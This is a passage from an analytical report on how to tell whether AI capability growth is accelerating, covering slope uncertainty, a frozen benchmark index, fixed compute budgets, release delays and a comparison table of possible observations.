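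Comparing two new periods with each other takes longer because both slopes are uncertain. With two one-year periods, the second slope has to be almost 5 points higher for an analyst to detect the increase four times out of five. A slope that rises by 7 points every year would reach that threshold by September 2028. If the slope rises by 2.6 points a year, detecting the increase as reliably would take two 18-month periods, ending in September 2029.

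These dates are optimistic because record scores are not independent. If the records carry only half as much information as independent observations would, every standard error is about 40% larger, and the smallest increase detectable over one year rises from 3.7 points to about 5.

A separate problem is that a single jump within a period can raise the fitted slope even if the pace hasn't changed. Suppose a one-year period has seven records, with the first on the old trend line and the other six 5 points above it. The fitted slope rises from 14.2 to 17.4. This could easily happen in a period that begins with GPT-6 Astra and continues with Fable 5.2. Starting the period with Fable 5.2 avoids the jump but makes the slope too low if that model's score is high by luck, so analysts should report both slopes.

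### Keeping the index fixed

Later releases can test for superexponential growth only if they are scored on the same version of the index. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the Intelligence Index went through three versions within about a week in September 2026. Although neither model changed, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 in the first version and 57 to 55 in the second, and the two tied at 53 in the third.

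The choice of benchmarks also affects slopes. Ho and colleagues refitted their scores 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The average yearly gain ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units in 95% of the refits, about 20% either side of the middle value. Switching benchmarks could therefore produce a change in slope as large as the roughly 25% increase measured up to Fable 5.2.

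Epoch AI could avoid this by publishing a frozen version of the index next to the current one, with fixed benchmarks, scoring rules and statistical method. The frozen version would need some tests that are very hard today, because the others will saturate. When it runs out of hard tests, Epoch AI could start a second frozen version and score the same models on both for several months. Comparing the two slopes over those months would show whether changing the tests had altered the measured pace.

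A frozen set of benchmarks gives companies more time to train for it. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that large developers report with their capabilities on benchmarks that no large developer reports. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Repeating the check for each new period would show whether the gap is growing.

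Epoch AI could also publish three-year forecasts now from all eight curves in its April 2026 comparison, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards.

### Several companies and other kinds of work

In November 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, which is about 5 ECI points, or four months of progress. If the leading companies are still that close, a general acceleration should show up in all their models within several months. If only one company's models improve faster, the cause is more likely to be something specific to that company, such as one large training run.

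There is some early evidence that several developers have models above the September line. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The September line stood at 168.2 on that date. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's 169.8, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had a model above the line in November. A revision of the index that raised all recent scores would produce the same pattern, which is another reason to have a frozen version.

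If AI in general is accelerating, the acceleration should also appear outside mathematics and programming. Recent gains there have been very uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which models control a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, an almost fivefold increase in the odds of success. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, it rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, a 1.8-fold increase in the odds. On a benchmark of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

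Comparing two models can show a gain, but detecting a change of pace requires results from several generations of models on the same tasks. Some new tests could be used this way. Bogaart and colleagues describe EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI can learn from experience. Models still do badly on it. Epoch AI also gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A pass mark can show only one change, when the first model reaches it. To show a trend, Epoch AI would have to publish how close each model comes to the standard and keep giving later models the same tasks.

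### Fixed budgets

Using more computing per answer can raise the record score without better models, and companies have room to keep increasing the computing they use. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 at the highest setting. At the next setting down, Fable 5.1 scored 65, one point lower, and cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.76. The Decoder calculated that Fable 5, in turn, had cost twice as much for 5.7% more performance.

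Testing every model at the same few budgets would separate the two effects. This would not necessarily make progress look slower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, so an index of best scores would understate the improvement.

Evaluators should set the budget in both tokens and dollars, because prices change independently of models. A price cut on reused input saved about $1.40 per task for Fable 5.1. Under a fixed dollar budget, that saving would let the model work longer and score higher, even though the model itself had not improved.

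The strictest budget allows no written reasoning. *Think Fast*, which studied how long a task models can do under this condition, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The forecast was much too low, and longer written reasoning cannot explain the gap. But this is one model, it gets nearly everything in the test suite right, and the wider range of 8 minutes to an hour spans almost three doublings. The result could equally reflect a one-time jump or faster growth.

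Evaluations also need a rule for tasks affected by safety filters. In one evaluation, filters blocked questions to Fable 5 in about 8% of the tasks, and a weaker model answered them instead. In the comparison of Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaderboard excluded nine such tasks for Fable and counted all 122 for Astra. Excluding or counting these tasks would work if the approach were the same for every model.

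### Dates for unreleased models

Public scores also depend on how long companies wait before releasing their models. Suppose capability inside the companies rises by 14.2 points a year and the delay before release grows from two months to five. Public scores then fall 3.6 points below their previous trend line. A drop of that size would have put them at the lower edge of Epoch AI's interval in mid-November 2026. If companies later return to a two-month delay, public scores regain the 3.6 points and appear to accelerate.

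Companies could prevent this confusion by recording when each large model finishes training and when it is released, and by giving an outside evaluator its score on the frozen index. The evaluator could keep the score secret until release. METR's comparison of Anthropic's internal models is a starting point, and another year of results would show whether the pace is still rising.

The observations in the table need not all agree. For example, if the slope keeps rising only in mathematics and programming, the acceleration is real but limited to those fields. The numerical limits assume one-year periods and the same scatter as in the records up to June 2026.

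| Observation | Steady line since 2024 | One new step | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on a frozen index, September 2026 to September 2027 | About 12 to 17 points a year | Above 17 | Above 17 |
| Slope in the following year | About 12 to 17 again | Within about 3 points of the year before | More than about 3 points above the year before |
| Best models of at least three companies | Each company keeps the common pace, apart from catching up | All speed up once, within several months of each other | All speed up, and do so again in the next period |
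| Fixed tasks outside mathematics and programming | No change of pace | One change of pace | A pace that rises from period to period |
| Scores at a fixed number of tokens and a fixed cost | Old slope | A higher slope that stays constant | A slope that keeps rising |
| Anthropic's internal models, dated by the end of training | Slope falls back from 29 towards 15 AECI points a year | Slope stays near 29 | Slope rises clearly above 29 |
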